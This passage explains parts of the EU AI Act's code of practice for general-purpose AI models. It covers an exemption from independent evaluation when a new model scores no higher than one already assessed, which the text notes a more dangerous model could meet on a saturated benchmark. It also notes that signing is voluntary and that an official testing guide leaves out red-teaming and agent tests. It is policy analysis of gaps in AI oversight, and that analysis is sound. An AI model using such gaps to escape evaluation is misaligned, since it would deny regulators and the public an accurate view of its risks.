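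The code normally requires a company to bring in independent evaluators, but the company can skip this for a particular risk if its new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. A more dangerous model could easily meet that condition on a saturated benchmark. The code reduces this danger by requiring up-to-date benchmarks, a safety margin, and no other reason to think the risk has grown.

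Companies do not have to sign the code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, whose rules for these models took effect in August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to follow a year later.

Official guidance on testing methods is also incomplete. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-team testing, tests of AI agents and expert capability assessment. Developers rely heavily on these methods to judge cyber and biological risk.
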